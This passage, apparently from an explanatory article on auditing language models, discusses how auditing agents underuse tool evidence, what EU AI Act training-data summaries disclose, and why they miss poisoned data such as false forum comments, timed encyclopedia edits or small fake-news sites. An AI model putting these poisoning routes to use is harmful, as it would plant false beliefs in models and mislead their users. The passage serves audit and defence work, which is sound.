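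Sheshadri and colleagues found that some failures came from the agent rather than the tools. Even when a tool provided useful evidence, the agent sometimes did not use the tool enough, could not pick out the relevant evidence, or failed to turn it into the right guess. A tool that works well in a demonstration may therefore add little to a real audit.

### What disclosure rules reveal to outsiders

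People outside the company usually have neither the weights nor the training data, but the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, calls for the names of the large public datasets they used. Companies must also list the domains that supplied the most content when they crawled the web themselves, which for larger companies means the top 10%.

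Such a list could show whether a model trained on a large state-owned news site. If a company names a public dataset, outsiders can also search it for a suspected claim, as researchers have done with FineWeb and CulturaX, but they would not know which documents the company had filtered out.

Nobody could use the summary to check for altered data, because it describes sources rather than individual documents. A false comment on a car forum would appear only under the forum's name, and a well-timed edit to an encyclopedia article only as "Wikipedia". A small site set up to publish false reports would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains. The company itself might not know about any of these changes, so even a complete and honest summary could leave them out.

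A search service would be more useful to an auditor. A company could let approved researchers submit a suspected claim and learn how many training documents match it and which sites they came from, without releasing the documents. The Allen Institute for AI goes further by publishing Olmo 3's training data, so anyone with enough storage can run the search. Either arrangement would help test a suspicion, but the auditor would still have to think of the right claim to look for.
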